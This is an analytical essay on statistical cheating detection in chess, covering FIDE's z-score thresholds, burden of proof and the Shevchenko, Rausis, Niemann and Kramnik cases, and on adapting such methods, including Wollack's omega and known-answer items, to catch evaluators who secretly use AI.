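Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a complaint, which must be in writing and list all the grounds known at the time. During a tournament, it goes to the chief fair play officer, or to the chief arbiter if there is no such officer. That official warns the complainant about the penalty for unfounded complaints, investigates and reports to the commission. A player who complains only after the tournament has to explain the delay. The commission can also open a case on its own initiative.

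The commission's chair can then appoint a panel of up to three investigators. FIDE's *Procedural Rules of the Fair Play Commission* forbid anyone from giving the panel instructions. The investigators consider physical evidence, observations and statistics, and can ask grandmasters for an opinion on the moves. If they all agree that no cheating occurred or that the evidence is too weak, they dismiss the complaint. Otherwise they must inform the accused in writing and accept statements and documents in reply. They then write a report with a proposed penalty. The full commission, which has at least 15 members, decides by majority vote whether to send the case to the Ethics & Disciplinary Commission.

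A chamber of that second commission (three members in Kramnik's case) judges the matter. FIDE's *Ethics and Disciplinary Code* (2024) allows an appeal to a separate chamber, and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). An appeal can leave the player worse off. Shevchenko kept his grandmaster title in the first decision but lost it in the final one, according to FIDE's announcement.

Under FIDE's 2024 regulations, a case of assumed cheating, which rests on the statistical presumption, goes through a "fast track" originally designed for lesser violations. The player can admit guilt and accept the ban, or have a single member of the ethics commission decide the case. The only possible penalty is a ban of one, two or three months, whereas the 2020 proposal listed bans of up to 15 years for cheating in general. The short ban makes it easier to defend a penalty based on statistics alone.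 It also gives innocent players a reason to accept the ban rather than fight it, even though accepting it means admitting guilt.

### Where the odds of 1,000 to 1 come from

An honest player exceeds FIDE's online threshold of 4.25 about once in 94,000 performances. From this and the "observed rate of cheating in online chess", FIDE calculates odds of about 1,000 to 1 that a player above the threshold cheated, and it uses these odds to justify the threshold. FIDE takes comfortable satisfaction in chess to mean a probability of 99% to 99.9%, and the odds are near the top of that range. Many people would call odds this high proof beyond reasonable doubt.

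FIDE does not state the observed rate, but a rate of about 1% produces its result. If $b$ is the base rate (the share of players who had help), $w$ is the test's power (the share of those players who exceed the threshold) and $\alpha$ is the share of honest players who exceed it, then

$$\text{odds of cheating} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{w}{\alpha}$$

If 10,000 of a million players cheat and every cheater scores above 4.25, the test flags all 10,000 of them and about 10.6 of the 990,000 honest players. The odds that a flagged player cheated are then 945 to 1. FIDE's figure therefore requires a power of 100%, or something with the same effect. The table shows what happens when fewer cheaters exceed the threshold.

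| Cheats above 4.25 | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 10.6 | 945 to 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10.6 | 95 to 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 10.6 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.08% | 8 | 10.6 | 0.8 to 1 |

With a power of 10%, the odds are already just below FIDE's minimum of 99%. The bottom row is for players who take one engine move in each of nine games, which raises their expected z-score by at most 1.1. If all cheats were this careful, more than half of the players above the threshold would be honest.

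FIDE's figure may still be about right, because the odds depend on the share of players who both cheat and exceed the threshold. If 1% of players copy an engine in game after game, the odds stay near 1,000 to 1 no matter how many others cheat lightly. An "observed" cheating rate probably consists mostly of such blatant cases. If so, it is the right rate to use in the formula with a power of 100%, but it can't also serve as an estimate of how many players cheat.

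For over-the-board chess, FIDE considers a threshold of 5.00 to be "similarly placed" given the rate of cheating. An honest player exceeds 5.00 about once in 3.5 million performances, so odds of 1,000 to 1 imply that roughly one player in 3,500 cheats blatantly. The 2020 proposal used 4.25 for all chess. At a cheating rate of one in 3,500, that threshold would give odds of only about 27 to 1. It would also flag about one honest player a year if officials ran the full test on all roughly 100,000 performances at prize events.

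The odds describe all players above the threshold as a group, and the case against a player who only just exceeds it is weaker. If the scores of assisted players follow a bell curve as wide as that of honest players, a score of exactly 4.25 is most incriminating when the assisted players' curve is centred on 4.25. Even then, a cheat is only about 8,400 times as likely as an honest player to get that score, which at a base rate of 1% gives odds of 84 to 1 that the player cheated.

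The same arithmetic explains why a score of 2.50 can support an accusation of cheating but is not enough on its own. About one honest player in 161 exceeds it. At a base rate of 1%, a score above 2.50 gives odds of cheating of at most 1.6 to 1. But if a witness's evidence has already made cheating as likely as not, the score raises the odds to up to 161 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. This calculation is valid only if the other evidence is independent of the moves. An opponent's complaint that someone played suspiciously well is not independent, since the strong moves produced both the complaint and the score.

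### Should the player carry the burden?

The presumption leaves part of the burden with FIDE, which must show that the approved method, applied correctly to the player's games and rating, gave a score above the threshold before the player has to answer it. Under the 2020 proposal, the player had to prove fair play on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), a lower standard than the commission's own. The 2024 regulations leave these standards to the ethics code.

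The presumption mainly shifts the burden of arguing about the assumptions behind the odds. The player has to find fault with the base rate, the test's power or the player's rating, which FIDE would otherwise have to defend in every case. The presumption changes less than it seems to, because a chamber that believed the odds were 1,000 to 1 would be comfortably satisfied without it.

There are good reasons for the shift. Officials can't search an online player's home, so the moves may be the only evidence. Without the shift, someone who copied an engine all week could escape by saying nothing. The player also knows things FIDE doesn't, such as how they prepared or how much they have improved since their rating was last accurate. A threshold fixed in advance also stops officials from demanding more proof against a popular player than against an unknown one.

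An accused player who was alone in a room has almost no way to prove that they had no help. A player who accepted FIDE's odds would need evidence about a thousand times as likely under fair play as under cheating to get back to even odds, and a character reference is not that strong. The realistic defence is to dispute the figure, for instance by showing that the rating was out of date or that the player had memorised many of the moves. This requires an expert in Regan's method, and each side pays its own costs.

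The comparison with doping also has limits. Tornelo's *International sports law and chess* likens liability without intent to a speeding offence, where the driver is guilty even if the speedometer was broken. Doping rules rely on a laboratory finding a banned substance in the athlete's body, but a z-score detects only unusually good moves, not a device or a helper. FIDE also defines this kind of cheating as the *deliberate* use of devices or outside advice, so it has to presume both the help and the intent.

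The shift seems defensible in chess, mainly because players earn their ratings in front of officials and because outsiders can examine Regan's method. Most employers of evaluators have neither a trustworthy baseline nor a tested method, so they have a much weaker case for it.

### Setting a threshold for evaluators

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a company's evaluators use undisclosed AI assistance, roughly the rate reported for text-heavy crowd work. If every AI user exceeds the threshold, odds of 1,000 to 1 that a flagged evaluator used AI now require a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,300, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.3. FIDE's threshold of 4.25 would give odds of about 40,000 to 1, which is stricter than necessary and would miss more AI users.

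The lower threshold depends just as heavily on the test's power. The rows below are for the evaluator who marks 70% of items correctly alone and 90% with an AI, if the company tests 200 of her marks. They assume that all of the company's AI users are like her and use the AI equally often, and that scores follow a bell curve.

| Items marked with AI | Average z-score | AI users above 3.3 | Odds that a flagged evaluator used AI |
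|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.2 | nearly all | 1,000 to 1 |
| Half | 3.1 | 39% | 390 to 1 |
| One in ten | 0.6 | 0.3% | 3 to 1 |

In the bottom row, a company with 10,000 evaluators would flag about eleven people, three of them honest, and miss nearly all of the 3,000 who used AI. If it trusted the odds of 1,000 to 1, it would confidently fire all eleven. Raising the threshold to 4.25 excludes AI users almost as fast as honest people, so the odds that a flagged person used AI improve only to about 4 to 1.

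Mass screening can also flag many honest workers. A company that tests 30,000 honest workers at a threshold of 2.50 flags about 186 of them. If it tests them every month on new work, it flags about 2,160 of them at least once in a year. Looking for other evidence afterwards only partly protects them. If one honest worker in ten has something odd in their computer logs, about 19 of the 186 will have both a high score and an odd log, and each of those cases could look convincing if presented alone. Raising the threshold to 3.3 reduces the number of honest workers flagged in a single round to about 13, and at 4.25 the company most likely flags none.

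A company therefore can't copy a threshold from chess. It has to measure how its own test behaves. To estimate power, it could ask volunteers to use AI on some of their work and count how many exceed the threshold. To estimate the false-alarm rate, it could test people who worked under supervision. If the test flags a share $F$ of the whole workforce, the base rate is then

$$b = \frac{F - \alpha}{w - \alpha}$$

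Suppose the test flags 9% of all evaluators at a threshold of 2.50, where the false-alarm rate is 0.6%. If it also flags 30% of the volunteers who use AI, then about 29% of the workforce uses AI. If it flags 60% of those volunteers, only about 14% of the workforce does. The volunteers have no reason to hide their AI use, but people who use AI secretly do, so the test probably catches a smaller share of them than of the volunteers.

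Very low false-alarm rates are hard to check. Among 2,000 supervised evaluators, about twelve should exceed a z-score of 2.50, which is enough for a rough comparison. Confirming the rate of one in 94,000 for a z-score of 4.25 would take hundreds of thousands of supervised performances, so in practice the company would have to assume that scores follow a bell curve. That is risky, as Regan found when he had to lower his raw z-scores. If the company's scores needed to be lowered by 15% and it didn't do so, an apparent 4.25 should have been about 3.6, which honest people reach about once in 6,600 performances. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that the person cheated would fall from 945 to 1 to about 67 to 1.

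### Accusing someone and certifying someone

A company that fires an evaluator for secretly using AI is accusing that person of misconduct and should have to prove it. Deciding whether to certify an applicant as a competent evaluator involves no accusation, so the company can fairly ask the applicant to demonstrate the skill. Similarly, a driving examiner doesn't have to prove that a candidate can't drive, and failing the test doesn't imply that the candidate was dishonest.

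Evidence that is far too weak to justify a punishment can therefore be a good reason to ask for a better demonstration. If a company does not know who did an applicant's take-home test, it can refuse to count the test and offer a supervised one. It should do this for all applicants or for a random selection, because retesting only those under suspicion still shifts the burden of proof onto them. Even then, an hour's paid retest would be only a nuisance to the 186 honest workers with scores above 2.50, whereas dismissing them would be a serious injustice.

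Withdrawing a credential is harder to classify. FIDE took away Shevchenko's grandmaster title as part of a penalty for misconduct, although players earn that title through their playing strength. An employer could judge misconduct and skill separately. Maria, the chemist who pasted forty answers into a chatbot, would face a hearing about those answers but could keep her certificate of skill. Tom, who does his own marking but does it badly, would not be penalised for misconduct but would fail a supervised retest.

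For the same reason, an employer can't treat the absence of proven cheating as proof of skill. A z-score compares people with their own record, so evaluators who are consistently right about 55% of the time score near zero, as do those who are consistently right about 95% of the time. A score below the threshold is also weak evidence that someone worked alone. In the middle row of the evaluator table, 300 of every 1,000 evaluators use AI, and the test flags 117 of them. Of the 883 people it doesn't flag, 183 (21%) use AI, compared with 30% of all evaluators. In the bottom row, the share stays at about 30%. An employer should treat everyone the test doesn't flag as innocent when it considers punishment, but it shouldn't certify anyone on that basis.

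### What an accused contractor would need

A contractor facing dismissal first needs written notice of the work in question, the rule they allegedly broke and the evidence, along with enough time to answer. In the Kramnik case, FIDE's chamber sent him each set of allegations as it arrived and extended his deadline when he asked. The rule also has to make clear what counts as breaking it, so an instruction not to rely "exclusively" on AI is a poor basis for an accusation, however good the statistics are.

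The contractor also needs to know how the company reached its z-score, including the predicted success rate for each item, the earlier work behind the baseline, the threshold, and the date the company set that threshold. The company should also disclose how many people it tested and how often, since a z-score of 3.3 is much weaker evidence if it came from a mass screening.

Nobody can assess a method that is kept secret. FIDE's chamber gave Kramnik the benefit of the doubt and did not rule that his statistical system was unreliable, because he had not fully disclosed it and the experts had only fragments of it. If a data company keeps its detector secret, the contractor can't refute it, so the contractor should get the benefit of the doubt.

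Companies have good reason to keep some material secret, because disclosure can spoil test items and teach people to avoid detection. They could let an independent expert examine the material in confidence, or disclose the items that a case depends on and then retire them. Regan has published his formulas, which mostly helps players who want to cheat lightly, and the test would probably miss them anyway.

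The evidence also has to remain available for an appeal. The chamber in the Kramnik case set aside material that complainants had supplied only as web links, because a linked page can change or disappear before another body hears the case. A data company should save the items, marks and logs, any AI answers used for comparison, and the exact version of the model that produced those answers. Developers replace models within months, after which it may be impossible to repeat the comparison.

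The reviewer who raised the suspicion should not decide the case, and a third person should hear any appeal, with the power to restore the contractor's access and pay. FIDE's panel, commission and chambers would be excessive for a contract worth a few hundred dollars. One independent reviewer might be enough, as FIDE lets a single member of its ethics commission decide minor cases. FIDE also keeps investigations confidential until they are complete. For a contractor who works through several platforms, confidentiality may matter more than the appeal, because a suspicion shared between platforms could lose them all their work at once.

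FIDE's penalty for reckless accusations has no obvious counterpart at data companies, where catching other people can be part of a reviewer's job. A company could at least measure how often its reviewers wrongly flag honest work by mixing work from supervised sessions into the cases they check. A reviewer who flags 5% of that work would, at the same rate, accuse 1,500 people in an honest workforce of 30,000, about eight times as many as a z-score threshold of 2.50 would flag.

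## What decided chess cases show

FIDE's rules let it presume cheating from a z-score alone, but it decided its best-known recent cases against grandmasters on the evidence of phones and confessions. In Kirill Shevchenko's case, the physical evidence was strong even though the statistics were close to ordinary.

### Shevchenko's phone

In October 2024, Shevchenko, then one of the world's top 100 players, played in the Spanish Team Championship in Melilla. FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* gives the first panel's account of the facts. His first two opponents complained that he kept leaving for the toilet. On the second day, a phone turned up in one of the toilets with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it. The chief arbiter had the room locked and waited to see who would come back. Shevchenko tried the locked door and did not use another toilet that was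 open. Officials expelled him, and he soon admitted using a phone during that day's game against Francisco Vallejo Pons.

He admitted that he had gone to the toilet several times and used the phone to open Lichess, a free chess site with a built-in engine, but he denied that this had influenced the game. He said he had stopped leaving the table around move 29 or 30. Nothing in the file showed that he had run an engine.

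Regan's analysis didn't settle whether Shevchenko had cheated. Because FIDE had the phone and the confession, a z-score of 2.50 would have counted as support. One engine gave a score above that, but all the newer engines gave lower ones. The scores for the Vallejo Pons game alone came close to the threshold, while the previous day's game looked honest. The panel found Shevchenko guilty of attempted cheating, which breaks the same rule as cheating, but it couldn't conclude that he had cheated.

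A single game was unlikely to produce a very high score. Regan's model skips the first eight moves, so if Shevchenko used the phone until move 30, there were about 22 moves to examine. If a grandmaster has a 55% chance of matching the engine on each of them, the expected number of matches is 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Even a player who matched on all 22 would have a z-score of 4.2, below the 5.00 that FIDE requires over the board when it has no other evidence. An unremarkable score from one game is therefore weak evidence that he had no help, particularly if he looked up only a move or two.

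The panel said a z-score of 4.5 would prove cheating from the games alone, but the current regulations set that threshold at 5.00. The panel cited no source for its figure. The tournament took place a month before those regulations came into force, so the panel may have used an older guideline, although the 2020 proposal had 4.25. It may also have made a mistake. The difference didn't affect this case because Shevchenko's scores were far below all three numbers. It would matter in a closer case, since honest players exceed 4.5 about twelve times as often as 5.00.

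### Should he have kept the title?

FIDE's Fair Play Commission had asked that Shevchenko lose his grandmaster title and serve a ban. The first panel saw two possible justifications for removing a title. One is that the evidence suggests the player earned it unfairly. The other is that grandmasters are ambassadors for chess, and a single act of cheating is inconsistent with that role.

The panel rejected the first ground because it had no evidence that Shevchenko had cheated in earlier over-the-board events. On the second, it thought most grandmasters who cheat should lose the title even if they earned it fairly, but the rules gave it discretion. Shevchenko had confessed, cooperated and shown remorse. He was 22 and had been receiving death threats. The panel found it hard to imagine a stronger case for letting a player keep the title. It banned him for three years, with one year suspended,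 and let him keep the title.

Both sides appealed. In August 2025, the appeal chamber revoked the title in a decision also called *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship*. The ethics code covers anyone who "uses or attempts to use" an electronic device, so the chamber considered an attempt as serious as a success. It accepted the confession as sufficient proof of cheating without statistical evidence. The Fair Play Commission had told the chamber that three of eight tests on the Vallejo Pons game exceeded 2.50. The Commission conceded that it couldn't pick out one game and ignore the other five tests, but argued that the results did not exonerate the player either.

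The two panels had much the same facts, and neither had evidence that anyone had played a move supplied by an engine. They disagreed mostly about whether opening a chess site on a hidden phone is already cheating or only a step towards it.

The appeal chamber looked at two precedents to decide whether Shevchenko should lose his title. Gaioz Nigalidze, who ran an engine on an iPod, received a three-year ban in 2015 and lost his title. Igor Rausis received a six-year ban in 2019 and also lost his title, even though he confessed. The chamber reasoned that suspending one year of Shevchenko's ban already accounted for the mitigating circumstances, so they did not justify letting him keep his title as well.

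This argument is about consistent punishment and does not depend on how well Shevchenko plays chess. The same decision allows him to work as a trainer, teacher or coach during the ban, so FIDE evidently didn't think he knew too little to teach chess. According to FIDE, the active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026.

### Rausis and the use of a long record

Rausis was a grandmaster in his late fifties whose rating had climbed to nearly 2700, at an age when most players are getting weaker. In July 2019, someone photographed him with a phone in a toilet cubicle at a tournament in Strasbourg. The picture went around the world, according to Chess.com's obituary *Isa Kasimi (Igors Rausis) 1961-2024* (he had changed his name). Yuri Garrett, then secretary of the Fair Play Commission, said at the time that the commission had been following a player for months because of Regan's statistics.

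FIDE's *Ethics Commission convenes in Lausanne Switzerland* (2020) describes the Rausis hearing. Regan testified about Rausis's games from October 2014 to April 2019. Rausis admitted cheating in Strasbourg and three times at earlier tournaments. FIDE considered his admission, remorse and personal circumstances, and the Nigalidze precedent, when it set the six-year ban.

In this case, the statistics and the phone supported each other. The games Regan analysed ended before Strasbourg, so the discovery of the phone could not have affected them. Four and a half years of games are far more informative than one game in Melilla. An honest late improvement might explain the moves and an urgent message might explain the phone, but both being innocent would be an odd coincidence.

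It is less clear what would have happened without the phone. The commission apparently watched Rausis for months because of his statistics without bringing a public case. He then confessed to three specific earlier incidents, which neither the photograph nor a z-score could have identified. Nobody had caught him at the time, and there may have been others he didn't mention.

### Niemann: two sets of games

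In September 2022, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating over the board, and no one found a device. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

Regan examined two years of Niemann's over-the-board games and found nothing abnormal for a player of his rating. In October, Chess.com published a 72-page report on Niemann's online play, concluding that he had probably cheated in more than 100 games, some for prize money, the latest in 2020. Chess.com also said it had no direct evidence that he cheated against Carlsen or in any other over-the-board game.

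Both findings can be right, because they concern different games. Chess.com looked mainly at fast games that Niemann had played at home as a teenager, and Regan looked at later games in tournament halls. Chess.com also had evidence beyond the moves, such as records of when Niemann switched to another window, and it reported that he had privately confessed to the site in 2020. Regan had the moves and the ratings, and a normal result from those cannot rule out a little well-timed help.

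A player who has cheated online is more likely to cheat over the board than one with a clean record. Online cheating shows a willingness to cheat, but in a tournament hall a player also needs a way to receive the moves. The amount of online cheating was also uncertain, as FIDE's investigators reportedly put it between 32 and 55 games.

An employer could face the same situation with an evaluator who once used a chatbot for tasks at home and has since done normal work in a supervised office. The home record is a good reason to examine other work done at home, but it is weak evidence about the office work. Normal work in the office also doesn't excuse the earlier chatbot use.

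FIDE later fined Carlsen for withdrawing without a valid reason but did not find him guilty of making a reckless accusation. That ruling came up again in 2026, when FIDE had to decide how freely another world champion could voice his suspicions.

### Kramnik and the evidence of streaks

Vladimir Kramnik had been the target of unsound match statistics in 2006. From September 2023 he posted his own statistics about named players, many of them concerning Titled Tuesday, a weekly blitz tournament on Chess.com that he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he published a list of twelve top players under a similar heading, with the comment "Enjoy". FIDE's resulting decision, *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*, contains a useful review of weak statistical evidence and describes how accusations can affect people.

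FIDE's investigators thought Kramnik relied on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. They consulted David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist; Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician; and Regan. They also used statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal's analysis of the winning streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. All the experts considered Nakamura's streaks consistent with normal human play. Regan and Sonas judged Rosenthal's method and conclusions sound, despite Kramnik's criticisms.

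Long winning streaks prove little when a player has played many games. Suppose a strong player mostly meets weaker opponents and wins 85% of games. The chance of winning 45 particular games in a row is $0.85^{45}$, or about 1 in 1,500. But a streak can begin after any game the player fails to win, which gives about 1,500 starting points in 10,000 games, so you would expect about one streak of at least 45 wins. Prolific online players accumulate that many games, and an accuser who searches through all of them will find any such streak.

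Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were normal statistical variation. This doesn't prove that all 50 played every game honestly, since a few assisted games would hardly change the pattern.

Kramnik replied that the experts had misdescribed his method, which looks for "overperforming streaks" rather than winning streaks. That complaint may be fair, but anyone who picks the most surprising stretch from thousands of games, by any measure, has to account for all the stretches they passed over.

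Regan, Smerdon and Sonas also objected to accuracy scores and performance ratings as proof of misconduct. Accuracy scores measure how closely a player's moves agree with an engine's, so they presumably depend on the positions played, as raw match rates do. A performance rating is the rating that would fit a player's results over a few games, and it varies widely. If two equally rated players never draw, each has a 5.5% chance of scoring at least 8 out of 10 against the other, a performance at least 240 points above their rating. An honest player who played ten such games every week would do this about three times a year.

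### What the panel decided about the accuser

Kramnik argued that he had published data and asked for investigations without accusing anyone. He said that "Cheating Tuesdays" was a joke about the event in general, that he wasn't responsible for how others read his posts, and that he had been answering insults. He also said that he had offered his statistics for independent review and that both FIDE and Chess.com had ignored him. The panel accepted part of this defence, and a majority credited him with integrity for offering to cooperate with FIDE's work against cheating.

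But he refused to answer the investigators' questions because he disputed their jurisdiction. The panel declined to rule on whether his system worked, as it remained largely undisclosed, and added that even a reliable system would not have excused disciplinary offences. It found his accusations reckless by two votes to one. The majority thought that an unvalidated method might have justified a private inquiry, but not naming people in public when FIDE had a confidential way to report suspicions.

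The dissenting member, panel chairman Khaled Arfa, argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation. He also thought the lack of validation should not count against Kramnik, because FIDE's experts had seen too little of the system to refute it. He pointed out that other leading players had voiced suspicions too, and he cited the ruling on Carlsen as a case where suspicion was reasonable even though the inquiry found no cheating.

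The majority's position seems stronger on validation, because only Kramnik could disclose the method and he chose to publish names first. If keeping a method secret protected accusers, they would be safest when they disclosed the least.

All three members found him guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. They noted that nobody else who runs an anti-cheating system, including Regan, publishes its results about named players. Besides the ban, they ordered twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine, but the panel held that the code doesn't allow a ban and a fine for the same offence.

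Kramnik appealed within FIDE and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He has also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by 5 December.

### The harm an accusation does

David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, told FIDE that the accusations had badly affected his sleep and concentration. He described panic attacks and, in June 2024, acute suicidal thoughts. His rating for rapid chess, a faster form of the game that FIDE rates separately, fell by 68 points. Kramnik denied accusing Navara of cheating and said that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his distress.

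Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular commentator, was a more frequent target. He died in October 2025, aged 29. Three people close to him said he had lost weight from stress and become obsessed with proving his innocence. FIDE's investigators mentioned his death without suggesting that the accusations had caused it, and Kramnik denies any link. Regan had found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games, but that result couldn't prove his innocence.

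The panel classed the accusations as unjustified, which under FIDE's code doesn't require proof that they were false. This seems right, because accusations start to do harm long before anyone can establish whether they are true, and often nobody ever does.

The drop in Navara's rapid rating could also mislead an investigator. By the Elo formula, a player who has dropped 68 points should score about 40% against opponents who used to be his equals. Someone who compared Navara's rapid games from before and after the accusations might conclude that he had stopped using an engine. Evaluators who know they are under suspicion may also work worse, or become so cautious that their grades change. A company that wants to compare their work over time should therefore do so before telling them about the suspicion, or at least give little weight to a decline afterwards. It should also keep lists of suspicious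 scores away from clients and colleagues, who will probably read them as accusations, as chess fans read Kramnik's.

### What was decisive, and which cases never appear

Neither Rausis nor Shevchenko lost his title because of a z-score alone. In Rausis's case, officials first used statistics to decide whom to watch. In Shevchenko's case, the statistics came last and added almost nothing to what the arbiters had already learned from his opponents and from finding a door locked.

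The older cases cited in the Shevchenko decisions show the same pattern. Nigalidze had his iPod, and another player, Vermeulen, had an engine on his phone. An amateur named Docx received a one-year ban for refusing a metal scan, without any finding that he had cheated. But FIDE's ethics commission held in a 2015 case against an amateur named Tetimov that circumstantial evidence can be enough without a device, if all of it together persuades the panel.

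The decisions cover only the cases that FIDE was able to prove, so they can't show how common cheating is or what share of it any method detects. Nor do they show that most cheats are caught through physical evidence, let alone that most carry a phone into the toilet. If a player hides a device well and uses it twice a game, nobody finds the device and the player's z-score stays low, so no decision is issued. Rausis's three earlier incidents would also have gone undetected if he had not disclosed them.

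The decided cases also come mostly from over-the-board chess, where arbiters could lock a door and watch who tried to open it. Chess.com's evidence about online players rarely goes before an independent panel, so online chess, the closest chess equivalent to remote evaluation, has the fewest public decisions to learn from.

Confessions also need careful reading. Two FIDE panels drew different conclusions from Shevchenko's confession, partly because he admitted using the phone but did not admit following an engine. An evaluator who says "I used ChatGPT" might mean that it checked her spelling or that it chose all her grades. The employer should ask which tasks she used it for and what kind of help it gave before deciding anything, and should not offer a lighter penalty for a vague admission.

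### Withdrawing an evaluator's credential

Only four players have lost the grandmaster title, according to Chess.com's *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*. One, Alexandru Crisan, had rigged tournament results, which casts doubt on whether he ever had the required strength. The other three, Nigalidze, Rausis and Shevchenko, lost theirs after using devices. Rausis had been a grandmaster since 1992, long before a phone could run a strong engine, so his offence in Strasbourg is hardly evidence that he earned the title unfairly.

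An employer would look for different evidence under each of the first panel's two grounds. If the complaint is that an evaluator never had the skill, secret AI help with last month's grading matters only if it casts doubt on the work that earned the credential. Shevchenko's case raised little such doubt, because he had earned his title in front of opponents and arbiters. The doubt is much greater for an evaluator who qualified with an unsupervised test at home, since they could easily have used AI on the test too.

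Mitigating circumstances such as youth, stress and remorse are reasons to shorten a punishment, and the first panel reasonably considered them when it asked whether Shevchenko was still worthy of the title. But they have no bearing on whether an evaluator can recognise a wrong answer in organic chemistry. An employer that left a doubtful certificate in place out of sympathy would pass the risk on to anyone who relied on the evaluator's grades.

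Misconduct can still be a reason to withdraw a certificate, because employers use certificates to choose people for unsupervised work and need to know about honesty as well as skill. But when one credential covers both, its withdrawal is hard to interpret. Shevchenko is no longer a grandmaster, and someone who knew only that might wrongly assume that he never played at that level. After proven misconduct, a company could instead suspend the evaluator's permission to work unsupervised for a fixed period, and leave the skill certificate in place unless the qualifying test itself was in doubt.

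## Testing evaluators with known answers and shared mistakes

A known-answer item is a task with an established correct answer that an employer mixes into an evaluator's ordinary work. One example is the dangerous command that Anthropic planted in its testers' sessions, where the correct answer was to refuse. Evaluators don't know which tasks are planted, so the items measure how well they perform in everyday work, not just in a qualifying test. If the employer picks tasks that popular AI models get wrong, the evaluator's mistakes may also show whether an AI did the work.

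### Why shared mistakes reveal more than shared right answers

An evaluator who gives the same correct answer as an AI may have copied it or may know the subject. Suppose an honest evaluator is right on 80% of the items that the AI gets right. A copier matches the AI on all of them, so each match is only 1.25 times as likely from a copier as from an honest evaluator. On items that the AI gets wrong, the honest evaluator might choose the same wrong answer 20% of the time. A match there is five times as likely from a copier, which makes one shared mistake about as strong evidence of copying as seven shared correct answers.

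Researchers have looked for copying in exams since at least the 1920s, and some of their methods count only identical wrong answers. *Posts on psychometrics*, a blog about testing, quotes the criticism that one such method ignores shared right answers, the students' overall performance and how tempting each wrong answer was. Ignoring how tempting an answer was can easily produce false accusations, because if half the class chose the same wrong answer, two students who both chose it probably didn't copy.

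Wollack's omega, published in 1997, avoids these faults and is now one of the most widely used copying statistics. Sunbul and Yormaz (2018), in *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters and Ability*, describe it as the observed matches minus the expected matches, divided by their standard deviation:

$$\omega = \frac{h - \sum P_i}{\sqrt{\sum P_i(1-P_i)}}$$

Here $h$ is the number of items on which the suspected copier gave the same answer as the suspected source. $P_i$ is the chance that an honest person of the copier's ability would have given the source's answer to item $i$.

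This is the chess z-score with the source in place of the engine. But in chess, the engine's scores help to predict how often an honest player would choose each inferior move. An exam has no such scores, so omega needs a separate model of which wrong answers an honest person would choose. It uses the nominal response model, in which a person of ability $\theta$ chooses option $v$ of item $i$ with probability

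$$P_{iv}(\theta) = \frac{e^{\xi_{iv}+\lambda_{iv}\theta}}{\sum_h e^{\xi_{ih}+\lambda_{ih}\theta}}$$

The intercept $\xi_{iv}$ describes how popular the option is with people of average ability, and the slope $\lambda_{iv}$ describes how its popularity changes with ability. Both come from the answers of many earlier test-takers. In a made-up item with three options, the intercepts are 0, 0 and −1 and the slopes are 1, 0 and −1:

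| Option | Average person ($\theta = 0$) | Very able person ($\theta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42% | 88% |
| Tempting but wrong | 42% | 12% |
| Plainly wrong | 16% | 0.6% |

If a very able person and an AI both choose the plainly wrong option, that is much stronger evidence of copying than if both choose the tempting one.

Habits unrelated to the subject can also produce matches. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's mistakes on 46 difficult science questions with those of three Claude models. AI models can favour certain positions in a list of options, so the comparison allowed for each model's own distribution of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 still shared more wrong answers with each Claude model than expected by chance, although one of the three results could have been luck. Comparisons of evaluators need the same allowance, because an evaluator may tend to answer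 "C" when unsure.

### Omega is weak when the source is nearly always right

*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) proves that if the probabilities $P_i$ are known, flagging the highest match counts is the most powerful test that uses only the count. In practice, someone has to estimate the probabilities. *An Algorithm to Improve Test Answer Copying Detection Using the Omega Statistic* (Maeda and Zhang, 2017) points out that omega depends on an accurate estimate of the copier's ability, which is hard to get because the copied answers contaminate it. Its algorithm tries to find and delete the suspect answers. AI help can contaminate an evaluator's record in the same way.

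Sunbul and Yormaz simulated an 80-question exam in which copiers took a quarter of their answers from someone else. When the copied questions were hard, omega detected between 56% and 100% of the copiers, depending on the abilities of the copier and the source and on how strict the test was. When the copied questions were easy, it sometimes detected none, particularly if the copier and the source were both able. It also falsely flagged up to 11% of honest pairs of weaker students, more than double the highest rate the test was supposed to allow. Each rate comes from only 100 pairs, so part of the excess may be due to chance.

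In an earlier simulation that Sunbul and Yormaz cite, omega was worse at detecting copying when the source was stronger. When the source was more than one standard deviation above average, copiers had to take 50% of the source's answers before omega caught at least half of them. When the source was more than two standard deviations above average, they had to take 80%. An AI that gets nearly everything right is an even stronger source, so comparing an evaluator's ordinary work with a good AI's answers will seldom expose occasional copying. The employer therefore has to look for tasks on which the AI fails.

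### Building a set of items

To build a set, the employer first needs tasks whose answers have been established without relying on AI, for instance by an experiment, a proof or a supervised panel of experts. It then runs each task several times on the models evaluators are likely to use, and keeps the tasks on which the models consistently give the same wrong answer. Finally, experts try the remaining tasks under supervision, which shows how often honest people make the same mistake.

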